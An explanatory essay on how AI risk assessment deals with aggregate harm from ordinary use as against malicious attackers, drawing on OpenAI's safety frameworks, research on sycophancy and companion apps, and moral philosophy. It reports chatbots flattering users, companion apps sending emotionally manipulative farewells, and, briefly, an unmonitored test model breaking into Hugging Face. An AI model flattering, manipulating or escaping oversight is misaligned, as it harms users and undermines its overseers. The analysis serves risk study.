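# Aggregate harm from ordinary AI use compared with harm from malicious actors

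## What the attacker does in a threat model

Before releasing a new artificial intelligence (AI) system, developers try to estimate how much damage it could do. Most of their methods come from security work, where the danger is an attacker, such as a terrorist, a thief or a hostile government. The assessor asks what the attacker wants, what obstacles the attacker faces, and how much the new system would help overcome them.

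AI can also cause harm in ordinary use, when people use a system for its intended purposes and do not want to hurt anyone. People ask chatbots for advice, company and help with their writing, and a chatbot may flatter them, take the place of their friends or pull their opinions towards everyone else's. Any one conversation may look acceptable even when the aggregate harm, the total across millions of conversations, is serious. Whether security methods can deal with aggregate harm depends on how much they rely on there being an attacker, which is easiest to see in a case that has one.

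### A novice and a known threat

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a specified harm could come about. It traditionally names an actor, a goal, the means and the obstacles. A bank's threat model for its vault might describe a burglar who wants cash, has a drill and one night to use it, and must get past a steel door, an alarm and a guard. The bank can then replace a vague worry about robbery with questions it can answer, such as how long the door would hold against the drill and how soon the guard would arrive.

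OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies the same idea to AI. It describes how OpenAI decides which dangerous abilities to watch for and what protections a model needs before release. In one of its threat models, on biological weapons, the actor is a "novice", which OpenAI defines as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The novice's goal is to create a biological threat already known to science, and the feared result is more frequent terror attacks by people without state backing. The main obstacle that AI could remove is the novice's lack of expertise, which includes having nobody to ask when the laboratory work goes wrong.

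What the AI adds to the novice's ability, compared with what the novice could do without it, is uplift. In symbols, with *P* for the probability of success:

uplift = *P*(success with AI) − *P*(success without AI)

A small difference in each attacker's chance of success can matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 novices try each year and AI raises each one's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The expected number of successes rises from one every hundred years to one every year. An individual novice still almost always fails, but a single success could kill thousands.

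OpenAI asks whether a model gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, but it does not publish a probability. ChatGPT appeared in 2022, so the baseline includes search engines but no modern chatbots. Fixing the year is useful because, if OpenAI compared each model only with the previous one, a series of small improvements could eventually enable a novice to make a weapon without any single improvement looking large.

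OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, gives a rough idea of what "meaningful" means. At the lowest of its three tiers, a model offers little beyond public information or a search engine, or gives experts a minor boost. The novice case is in the middle tier, where the model's help resembles a direct conversation with a specialist and lets the novice find and fix mistakes that would otherwise end the project.

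Developers run capability evaluations to test what a model can do. OpenAI wants these to approximate everything that the adversary in the threat model could get out of the system, so its testers use the most powerful settings, the best supporting software and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses a request. If the company plans to let outsiders download the model, the testers may train it further, because an attacker could. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since someone may later find a better way to draw the ability out. Other developers have similar aims. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of several companies' policies by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists the intention not to underestimate a model's full capabilities as one of the shared elements.

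The results matter because they help show whether a model has reached a threshold at which someone must act. OpenAI has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" when it opens a new route with no ready precedent. In biology, the novice case falls under High, while Critical covers a model that could help an expert develop a dangerous new agent or could carry out the whole process without a human. A High model must have strong safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it, and the model itself must be tightly secured. At Critical, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

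The results of automated tests go into a report, which an internal Safety Advisory Group uses to make a recommendation to the company's leadership. This procedure leaves room for judgement, and OpenAI leans towards caution in at least one respect. It explains in the companion document that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. OpenAI has already applied the novice threshold. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of three models released in July, it treats all three as High in biological and chemical risk.

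### Five criteria for a risk worth tracking

Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if the resulting risk meets five criteria.

1. Plausible. OpenAI must be able to identify a causal pathway to severe harm that frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, makes possible. The novice's pathway runs from a question to a useful answer, then to successful laboratory work and an attack.
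2. Measurable. Evaluations must exist, or OpenAI must be able to build them, for capabilities that closely track the potential for the harm. Domain experts can write questions about laboratory problems and check a model's answers.
3. Severe. The harm must amount to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or to hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. Net new. Nobody can at present bring about the outcome "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost" with existing tools, such as those of 2021, and without frontier AI. A state laboratory could make a known biological weapon long before chatbots. A novice could not, and the words about the threat actor let the case through.
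5. Instantaneous or irremediable. Either people feel the severe harm as soon as the outcome occurs, or the harm is bound to follow because no feasible remedy exists. An epidemic that has begun to spread fits either description.

OpenAI deliberately set the third criterion high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. It handles many lesser harms through other safety work. Below the tracked list, it keeps a second list of "research categories" for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet all five criteria. These include nuclear weapons and a model's ability to underperform deliberately in tests. Persuasion is on neither list because OpenAI judged that it did not fit the criteria and removed it in version 2. Critics dispute that decision. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects more generally that OpenAI's framework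 applies only to specific, named and measurable risks.

These criteria are still the published ones, but OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, that it would "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite already in progress. Two events had prompted it. Astra, a model in development, appeared to have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during testing. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped.

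No third version of the framework had appeared by early December 2026. OpenAI still used the existing framework's levels when it released Astra on 3 September, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model as the company's first to reach Critical in cybersecurity. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", meaning structured safety arguments for training runs. The August plan was to join up monitoring, alignment (making models behave as their developers intend) and security across training and deployment. All of this concerns powerful models that escape control or fall into the wrong hands, and the plan contains no proposal about harm from ordinary use.

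### Five things the attacker supplies

Go back to the novice and look at how much of the assessment rests on there being a novice at all.

Attacks can be counted because each has a date, a place and victims. OpenAI can therefore describe the risk as a rise in the "likelihood and frequency" of terror events, a phrase that would mean little if nobody could tell one event from the next. The OpenAI companion document goes further, and its main numerical example of severe harm refers to deaths or losses "arising from a single incident".

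The attacker also provides a baseline, the same person without AI. The comparison is clean because the novice wants a weapon in both cases, so the assessor can change only the tools and attribute the difference to the AI. The difference is hard to measure in practice, but there is little doubt about what to measure.

The trigger comes from the list of obstacles. If the novice fails for lack of expert help with laboratory work, an AI model that gives such help removes the obstacle, so the tester checks whether the model can give it. The framework's threshold is roughly the ability to remove the threat model's main obstacle.

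The attacker in a threat model also gives defenders a place to intervene. OpenAI lists three protections against malicious users: the model refuses to help and resists attempts to trick it, monitors catch people who get past the refusals, and the company limits access to users it has reason to trust. All three work by separating attackers from other users. The model may occasionally refuse to help a student with biology homework, but the burden on other users is small compared with the harm prevented.

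Finally, the attacker is someone to blame, though the framework has no heading for this role. If a novice makes a weapon, the novice is the wrongdoer, and the developer faces the narrower charge of failing to provide safeguards it had promised. An investigator could check that charge by comparing the safeguards with the promise.

A threat model can fill these places without an attacker. OpenAI considers separate safeguards for a malicious user and for a "misaligned model", one that causes the harm on its own. It also tracks AI self-improvement, where the danger is that AI research becomes too fast for human oversight to keep up, which can happen without anyone intending harm. One version of the Critical threshold for self-improvement is a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. This gives the assessor something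 to measure, a baseline year and a trigger.

Engineers have also long assessed risk without assuming an attacker. In probabilistic risk assessment, used in industries such as aerospace and nuclear power, they trace sequences of events that could end in an accident and estimate how likely each sequence is and how bad the result would be. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same for AI. It criticises current practice for testing a selection of commonly cited hazards. It proposes starting from a system's properties and following causal paths outwards into society, estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, where exact figures aren't available. This search is much wider, and an assessor who followed it would be unlikely to overlook ordinary use. But a method without an attacker still needs an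 end point that everyone can recognise, as nuclear engineers have in damage to the reactor core.

### A flattering answer in the same template

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her brother has missed their mother's birthday again, and asks whether she is right to stop speaking to him. The chatbot replies that her feelings are valid, that she has been patient for long enough and that she owes him nothing. If the facts do not warrant this reply, it is sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or affirm the user without good reason. It is hard to tell from the conversation, because the chatbot has only her side of the story. Now suppose several million people, each with a quarrel of their own, get a similar answer.

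The case meets the five criteria better than one might expect. There is a plausible pathway, since some people who are told they are right will not make the phone call they would otherwise have made. A tester can measure how often a model takes the user's side, though that rate may not track how many families break apart. The definition of severity sets totals but doesn't specify how many events may contribute to them, so two hundred billion dollars of damage could be $200 each for a billion people. The definition leaves out most of what a family loses in an estrangement because it is neither a grave injury nor a sum of money, not because the harm is spread across many people.

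The fourth criterion may or may not be met. Friends flattered each other in 2021, and newspaper columnists advised millions of readers at once. But no columnist wrote privately to each of those readers about their own brother and took their side, and the phrase "at that scale" might cover that difference. The fifth criterion is the hardest to meet because families drift apart slowly and sometimes reconcile.

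The larger difficulty is finding the five things that the attacker used to supply. It is unclear what to count, because the message is harmless enough on its own. The assessor could count conversations, people who received several such answers, or siblings no longer on speaking terms, and these would give different totals and perhaps different verdicts. Existing tests do not settle the question. In the Astra report, OpenAI examines a neighbouring problem, emotional reliance on the chatbot among users under 18, as part of its general safety testing. The test conversations are deliberately difficult, and the company warns against reading the scores as estimates of how often such behaviour occurs in typical use. This design is sensible for finding weaknesses in a model, but adding up harm over a population requires knowing that frequency.

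Comparing outcomes with and without AI is even harder in the woman's case. The novice fails to make a weapon without AI, but the woman might have asked a friend who would have flattered her just as much, an aunt who would have told her to ring him, or nobody. She also came to the chatbot undecided, and the conversation may have changed what she wants, so the assessor can no longer hold her goal constant and vary the tools.

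A chatbot needs no rare ability to take a user's side in a quarrel. Much weaker systems than today's can do it, so there is no capability threshold that triggers the danger. The usual evaluation also measures the wrong thing for this case. In the novice case, testers want to know the most a model can do, so they use its highest settings and remove its refusals. That maximum matters little in the quarrel case, because almost any model will flatter a user who tells it to. The relevant measure is how the model usually behaves, at ordinary settings, with people who want honest advice.

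The developer can intervene by retraining the model, which changes its manner in every conversation at once. Nobody can do that with flattering friends. In this one respect, ordinary use is easier to deal with than an attacker, who will look for a way round. The safeguards used against attackers don't fit this case, because a monitor looking for malicious users would find none, and refusing to discuss families would be absurd. Blame is also divided. The woman asked for an opinion, the chatbot gave one that pleased her, and the developer, let us suppose, trained it on the reactions of people who liked being agreed with. The developer is the obvious candidate for responsibility because it has the most power to change things, but nobody set out to part the woman from her brother.

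So the developer has the means to act but no agreed sign of when to use them. To define one, an assessor has to settle three questions that the attacker settles implicitly in a threat model. The first is what to count, which could be messages, conversations, people, or something visible only in a whole population. The second is what to compare the chatbot with, since the user might otherwise have turned to a wise aunt, a flattering friend, or no one. The third is how much harm is too much when no single answer is bad enough to stop.

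## Aggregate harm defined and told apart from accidents, misuse and structural risk

The woman who stops speaking to her brother is one of several million people who received a flattering answer. An assessor can use four conditions to tell which other cases belong in the same category as hers.

1. Many interactions contribute to the harm. They may involve millions of people, or one person over several years.
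2. Each interaction is acceptable or nearly so. A reviewer who saw it alone would have no good reason to stop it.
3. The total is serious.
4. Nobody means to do harm.

Harm is aggregate only if it meets all of the first three conditions. If it fails condition 2, it is widespread but not aggregate. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, describes COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones, and it probably contributed to thousands of unjust decisions. But even one person kept in jail because of a mistaken score has suffered a serious harm, which is reason to act without adding up the cases.

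Under condition 3, change alone doesn't count as harm. People ask for advice because they want it to change what they do, and studies of AI companions have found that users feel less lonely for a while after talking to one. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) therefore ask assessors to name a specific bad outcome and examine how AI use relates to it. Their term "accumulative AI risk" focuses on how one exchange affects the next. They imagine a user who keeps asking whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted, and an assistant that gradually learns which explanations the user accepts. Aggregate harm also includes simpler cases, such as a million people each getting one flattering answer and never coming back.

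Condition 4 concerns intent. A thief who takes one cent from each of ten million bank accounts also causes aggregate harm, $100,000 in total. The woman's case differs from the thief's because it involves no bad intent. The phrase "ordinary use" only partly ensures this, because it describes the users but not the intentions of whoever is behind the system, who could be an attacker rather than a company.

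### Who suffers the total

Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, distinguishes three kinds of harm from AI, using a biased facial recognition system as her example. A person whom the system wrongly singles out suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of these harms across the affected group. Societal harm is damage to an interest that everyone shares, in this case living in a society that treats its citizens equally. It also affects people whose faces the system never scans.

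Aggregate harm can take any of these forms. Years of conversations with a chatbot may leave one person unable to manage without it, millions of people may each be harmed slightly, or opinions across a society may become less varied. Smuha observes that societal harm usually comes from a widespread or repeated practice rather than a single occurrence.

She also explains why the people affected rarely complain. They may not notice the harm, may be unable to prove its cause, or may find it too small to be worth a lawsuit. They may also have agreed to the practice because they gain from it, although part of the harm falls on someone else. All of this applies to the woman, who liked the chatbot's answer, while her brother never used the chatbot. Regulators have a similar difficulty. According to Lund's *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis for Sweden's National Board of Trade, European Union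 rules mainly respond to illegality or clear individual harm, and the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems are hard to tie to either.

Smuha follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg in defining harm as a *wrongful* setback to an interest. By this definition, the estrangement of a million siblings would not count as harm if nobody did anything wrong. It could still count if the developer was careless and carelessness is a wrong, but then the assessor would have to settle blame before counting anything. It is simpler to count the setback first, because the siblings lose the same thing whatever a court later decides about the developer.

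### Misuse, accident and structure

By 2019, people commonly divided the risks of AI into misuse, where people use AI unethically, most clearly out of malice, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm. They proposed also looking at structure, meaning the way a technology changes people's incentives and surroundings. Their example is the European railways before the First World War. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, but their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which many historians think helped to bring about the war.

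Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest recognising such cases by asking whether the risk would fall much if one agent behaved differently. After an avalanche, asking why the slope became so steep may help more than looking for the skier who set it off.

Whether flattery is a structural risk depends on whose behavior changes. One user who stops asking for advice hardly changes the total harm, but a dominant developer can reduce it a great deal by retraining its model, so the risk is not structural in that sense. It becomes structural if competition stops developers from reducing flattery, because a company that makes its chatbot less agreeable loses customers to one that doesn't. Structural risk can also exist without aggregate harm. For example, AI might help states find each other's nuclear missiles and so push them to strike first in a crisis, in which case the damage would come from a single catastrophe.

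*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) divides risks more finely, partly by who, if anyone, has bad intent. The user has bad intent in misuse, and the AI system does in misalignment, where it knowingly causes harm that its developer did not want. Mistakes and structural risks have no adversary. The paper uses "knowingly" broadly enough to include a bias that the model picked up in training, so flattery that the developer dislikes could count as misalignment.

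Flattery that the developer tolerates is harder to place in this scheme. A mistake is a short sequence of outputs that directly causes harm, which doesn't describe a quarrel that millions of flattering answers help along. The harm isn't structural either if one developer could prevent it by changing one system. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their risk areas overlap and leave gaps. They limit their paper to risks with an adversary, leaving out mistakes because ordinary testing should deal with most of them, and structural risks because a developer can rarely fix them alone.

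The forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, written with the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, avoids the sorting problem by treating structure as a perspective one can take on any risk. An assessor can then ask how much of the harm from flattery would be prevented by better incentives, without first deciding whether the harm is structural.

### Whether a known side effect can be an accident

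In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger criticized the two older categories. He argued that "accident" makes a harm sound unpredictable and so excuses developers who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests someone who wants to destroy the world. He thought most of the danger came from people who fit neither description because they were willing to accept some risk to everyone for a large benefit to themselves. "A known side-effect is not an accident," he wrote in the discussion that followed. Krueger was writing about human extinction, but his description also fits a company that earns money from flattery and knows that it harms some families.

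Many of the replies defended the word "accident". John Wentworth associated industrial accidents with obvious risks that nobody had dealt with. Rohin Shah, the first author of the Google DeepMind paper, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. He thought "structural" was the more forgiving term, since it suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Steven Byrnes mentioned the official inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident, which assigned much blame. But Olivier Coutu noted that road safety specialists are abandoning "accident" because it suggests that no one is at fault. Krueger called Shah's argument a good point and said he mainly objected to treating accident and misuse as the only two options. Byrnes agreed with that objection.

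Published definitions differ in the same way. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) counts unintended harmful behaviour as an accident when it emerges because designers gave a system the wrong objective, and a chatbot trained to win approval fits that description fairly well. The systems safety research that *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on defines an accident as an undesired outcome and a hazard as a condition that could lead to one. Neither definition requires the harm to be a surprise. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reserves "accident" for cases where developers have good intentions and follow reasonable safety practices, so harm that a company knew about and did nothing to stop would not qualify.

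So the participants were partly arguing about a word that can mean "unwanted" or "unforeseeable". The harm from flattery may well be unwanted yet entirely foreseeable, so it is clearer to record what the developer wanted separately from what it knew.

### Intent and the mechanisms of harm

Hoffmann, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), identified six mechanisms of harm by studying more than 200 real cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies on news reports. She then checked the six against a random sample of 200. The intentional mechanisms are harm by design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The unintentional ones are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", in which a system works as intended but does damage because of where and how people use it.

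Aggregate harm from ordinary use fits best under integration harm. One of Hoffmann's examples is the software that Starbucks used to match its workers' shifts to the expected number of customers. A single changed shift would have been a nuisance, but employees' hours changed constantly, often at short notice, which made it hard for them to plan their lives or count on an income.

Hoffmann's data can't show how common such harm is, however. AI failures were the most common mechanism in her sample, involved in 89 of 200 incidents, but harm without a distinct event rarely gets into an incident database. For that reason, her study excludes overreliance on AI in education and the effects of AI companions on human relationships.

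She also warns that intent is a spectrum, with negligence and recklessness between the clear cases. A commenter on the *Clarifications* post listed five grades of intent from law, or four if the two kinds of known side effect are combined. The case of a flattering chatbot would fall under different mechanisms in Hoffmann's scheme depending on which of these states of mind its developer had.

| State of mind | What the developer wants and knows | Legal grade | Likely mechanism |
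|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | It wants users to lose their friends, because lonely people chat more | Intent | Harm by design |
| Foreseen and accepted | It knows that flattery damages some friendships and keeps it because users like it | Oblique intent if the damage is a known side effect, recklessness if it is a known chance | On the border between harm by design and integration harm |
| Negligent | It never checked, though it should have | Negligence | Integration harm or AI failure |
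| Unforeseen | It could not reasonably have expected the damage | Accident | Integration harm or AI failure |

The conversations could be identical in all four rows. An outsider can rarely tell the rows apart, because the evidence lies in a company's internal decisions. Hoffmann treats borderline cases as unintentional unless something shows otherwise. Insiders may struggle too, since the employee who reads the complaints may foresee harm that the manager who approves the release does not. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that organisations can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure without negligence or malice.

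### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

A study of companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend or romantic partner, shows how hard it is to establish intent. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six popular apps, using the language model GPT-4o to play the user. After four exchanges, GPT-4o sent a goodbye and the researchers recorded the app's reply. They did this 200 times on each app, and then two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

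On five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies (37.4%) were manipulative. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The manipulative replies included complaints that the user was leaving too soon, claims that the chatbot needed the user, and hints that it had more to tell. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for mental wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies in 200 attempts.

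The abstract calls these "real farewells", although only the apps' side of the conversations was real. The rate also applies only to conversations in which someone says goodbye. In three sets of conversations with human users, users did so in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations. If the five apps had similar rates, manipulative farewells would occur in roughly 4% to 9% of their conversations. That would still be a great many conversations, since Chai and Replika alone have millions of active users, according to the Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025).

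De Freitas and colleagues then measured the effect on people. In one experiment, 1,161 participants talked to a companion for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye, and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. They could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. After a neutral reply, they stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. When the companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other tactics kept them for 42 to 63 seconds. Curiosity and anger helped explain why people stayed, but enjoyment did not. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after a five-minute conversation as after a long one.

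In a further experiment, 1,137 people read a farewell exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it, on a 100-point scale. The rating was 74 when the companion grabbed the user by the arm, against 46 for a neutral goodbye. It was 43 for the "one more thing" reply, which is not significantly different from neutral. The tactic that held people longest therefore didn't seem to make them more likely to quit the app, so companies are unlikely to lose enough customers over it to abandon it.

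An extra 82 seconds is a trivial loss for one person, which makes this a good candidate for aggregate harm. Harm is not yet established, because the researchers measured time and messages and left any damage to mental health for later work. They also leave open whether the behaviour comes from the developers' instructions or emerged in training, and whether the designers know how common it is. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) suggests badly chosen training objectives as one possible cause of harmful traits in companions. On Character.ai, users may also intend the behaviour, since they create many of the characters and may write clinging ones.

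### Taking away the bad intentions

One way to find out how much an attacker matters in such cases is to imagine that nobody aims at the harm any more, and ask how much of it would be left:

remaining share = harm if nobody aimed at it ÷ harm as things stand

Here, someone aims at a harm if they want it for its own sake or as a means to something else. The share is 0 when all of the harm depends on an attacker and 1 when none of it does.

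For companion apps, the share is unknown. If a manager wrote instructions to make departing users feel guilty, removing that aim would remove the instructions and most of the manipulative farewells. If the farewells came instead from training that rewarded long conversations, they would continue even if nobody intended them. The result for Flourish shows that a companion app can manage without such messages, but not why the other five produce them.

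A developer may know that flattery keeps customers. It wants the customers but doesn't want to break up families, so if the harm being assessed is estrangement, nearly all of it remains when intent to harm is removed. If the harm is dependence, and the developer keeps its customers by making them dependent, then dependence is the means to its profit and the developer counts as an attacker. So the classification of the same company and product depends on which harm the assessor has named. Indifference to known damage is arguably bad enough to be removed as well, in which case the developer would retrain the model and much of the estrangement would stop. But a company could then become an attacker on the day its managers learned of the damage from an internal memo, even if the conversations stayed the same.

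A user who asks for flattery is a much easier case. She wants comfort and means no harm to anyone, so the remaining share is 1. Her request weakens the complaint she could make on her own behalf, but it doesn't weaken her brother's, because he never agreed to anything.

Suppose instead that the owner of a chatbot quietly adjusts it to favour one political party. Each answer leans only slightly and the users are all innocent, yet the total could affect an election. Even if the owner sincerely believes that the country will benefit, he is an attacker, because he is aiming at the effect that the assessor counts as harm, which is covert influence over voters. Hoffmann similarly classes the cases of Naver, Coupang and Amazon India, which allegedly rigged their rankings to favour their own products, as harm by design. She adds that even minor manipulation can matter on a platform with so many customers.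 Without the owner's adjustment, the chatbot might still have some political leaning from its training data, so the remaining share could be above zero.

The scammer's case shows that a conversation can look harmless even when the user is an attacker. He asks for a polite email to a customer about an unpaid invoice, as thousands of honest businesses do every day. Hoffmann notes that a model can't detect the malice behind such a request, so safeguards strict enough to block fraudulent emails would probably block legitimate ones too. Yet if the scammer gave up his aim, the fraud would end and the remaining share would be close to 0. His case also fails condition 2, because even a single victim who loses her savings has suffered a serious harm.

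Total harm can therefore be attackerless to a greater or lesser degree. A particular person may clearly intend a harm or clearly not, but the harm from a widely used chatbot can have several sources at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a companion app keeps its users online for 100 million unwanted hours a year, and that deliberate instructions account for 30 million of them. Removing the instructions would be worthwhile, and an investigator might reasonably want to know who wrote them. The other 70% of the hours have no culprit, and to reduce them the company would have to change how the app normally behaves.

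## Whether many very small harms make a large one

Anyone who worries about flattering answers because there are so many of them is relying on an argument with three premises:

1. Each interaction does a little harm on average.
2. Small harms add up.
3. The number of interactions is vast.

One argument is that many very small harms add up to a large total. Carlini (2025), a computer security researcher, applies this to financial harm in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*. He presumes that companies will guard against any single AI mistake that could cost billions. But he finds it "entirely plausible" that models doing jobs beyond their abilities will cause a billion dollars of harm spread over a few hundred million people, or a few dollars each.

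As an equation:

total harm = number of interactions × average harm per interaction

Total harm is the number of interactions multiplied by the average harm per interaction. The number should include only interactions that could do the harm in question. A companion app's manipulative farewell, for example, can occur only when the user says goodbye. The average should be net of benefits, and a small harm can outweigh a small benefit. In a World Health Organization trial, the cholesterol-lowering drug clofibrate seems to have killed more people than it saved, although the rate of fatal complications was only about 1 in 1,000 a year.

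An average also doesn't show who bears the harm. If 100 million users lose an average of one cent each, the total loss is $1 million. That could mean everyone loses one cent, or that 100 people lose $10,000 each and the rest lose nothing. Most people would worry far more about the second case, and much of the dispute over adding small harms is about this difference.

### Contributions too small to notice

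One objection to the second premise is that a loss too small to notice is no loss at all, so even a million of them add up to no harm. Parfit (1984) answered this objection with a thought experiment in *Reasons and Persons*. In the "Bad Old Days", each of a thousand torturers has one victim and turns a switch on that victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but the thousand turns together cause severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. Every victim suffers as much as before, yet no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thought each of these "Harmless Torturers" acts just as wrongly as he did in the Bad Old Days.

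He offered two explanations. Pain may get worse by an amount too small for the sufferer to notice. Each torturer would then add a tiny amount of pain to each of a thousand people, and the total would equal what he used to inflict on one person. Alternatively, each torturer may act wrongly because he belongs to a group that together causes great suffering, even if he causes none alone.

To separate the explanations, Parfit imagined a single torturer acting alone, whose victims already happen to be in about as much natural pain as five hundred turns would cause. He presses his button once. He adds a tiny amount to each victim's pain but belongs to no group, so his act is wrong only under the first explanation. Parfit was inclined to think it was wrong, but recommended the appeal to groups as less controversial. He later changed his mind, writing in a rough draft called *What We Together Do*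 (1988) that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to what groups do together.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, doubts that pain can get worse without feeling worse, and tries to manage without either explanation. Many apparent cases of harmless contributions, he argues, involve a trigger. Suppose a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25 and sends for a new crate each time he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 leads to the raising and killing of 25 more chickens. A shopper who doesn't know where the count stands should therefore expect to cause

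1/25 × 25 = 1

extra chicken's suffering, the same as if the butcher ordered each bird separately.

Kagan then argues that the torture machine must work in a similar way. If the victim is asked "Are you in pain?" at every setting from 0 to 1,000, he says no at the start and yes at the end, so his answer must change somewhere, if only from a confident no to a hesitant one. At least one step therefore changes how he feels, and a torturer who doesn't know which step he is taking has some chance of taking one that does.

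The philosopher Julia Nefsky rejects this argument. According to Venkatesh's *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* (2023), she replies that the boundary between less and more pain may be so vague that no single step crosses it. Her opponents object that this leads to the paradox of the heap, in which taking away one grain of sand never destroys a heap but taking away all of them does. Nefsky answers that everyone has to face that paradox, so it doesn't refute her view. Gunnemyr finds a different gap in Kagan's argument, which assumes that only perceptible differences matter. The victim may cross a threshold without being able to perceive it. Budolfson challenges the expected-harm calculation that Kagan and others use. A shopper may have good reason to think that sales are far from the next trigger, so that her chance of causing an order is well below 1 in 25.

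In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023), Nefsky argues that an act may help to bring about an outcome without by itself making the difference between one outcome and another, so a small contribution isn't necessarily pointless. She thinks that appealing to group membership can't replace such an account, because a person who believes her contribution is useless has no reason to see it as doing her part. There may also be no group project to join. In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, she points out that drivers who damage the environment aren't trying to do anything together. The same is true of people asking a chatbot about their brothers.

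Most of this dispute concerns what one person among many should do. A developer's position is simpler because its model takes part in every conversation. The developer resembles a torturer in the Bad Old Days, who turns the switch a thousand times and whose total effect nobody disputes. The assessor can compare two versions of the model across all conversations without deciding whether any single answer crossed a threshold of harm.

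The difficulty returns when there are several developers. Venkatesh discusses a chemist, George, who is offered a job in chemical weapons research and knows that if he refuses, someone else will do it. His refusal would not reduce the harm from the research, however large that harm is. Likewise, if users of a retrained chatbot took their quarrels to an equally flattering rival, the retraining would prevent less harm than the multiplication gives.

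Parfit's story of the torturers is also only partly comparable to AI use. In the story, all the tiny increases in pain fall on the same victims, each of whom ends up in severe pain. The nearest parallel is one person who has thousands of conversations with a companion app. If a million people each get one flattering answer, each person suffers at most one tiny harm, and showing that the total is grave requires a further argument.

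### Many small losses against one grave loss

In an example T. M. Scanlon published in 1998, Jones has had an accident in a television station and is receiving agonising electric shocks. Switching off the power would save him, but many viewers would miss the end of the World Cup final. Scanlon thought that Jones should be rescued however many people are watching, because each viewer can complain only about missing part of a match, and nobody suffers the sum of the complaints. Larry Temkin's "Lollipops for Life" similarly compares one person's life with a lick of a lollipop for each of a great many people.

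If these verdicts are right, an assessor can't show that many trivial harms are as bad as a death just by adding them up. The verdicts are still compatible with a middle view called limited aggregation, which holds that many smaller harms can together outweigh a larger one if they are close enough to it in severity. On this view, a million broken legs can outweigh one person's two broken legs, but no number of sore throats can outweigh a death. An estrangement between siblings might be serious enough to count against graver harms, while a slightly worse mood after a conversation probably would not.

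In *Aggregation Within Lives*, Temkin (2008) suggests that such limits sometimes apply within one life as well as across many. A lifetime of mild irritations may never be as bad for someone as a short period of torture. So even when all the small harms fall on one person, the assessor must judge whether they combine into something worse, as the turns of the switch do, or remain separate irritations.

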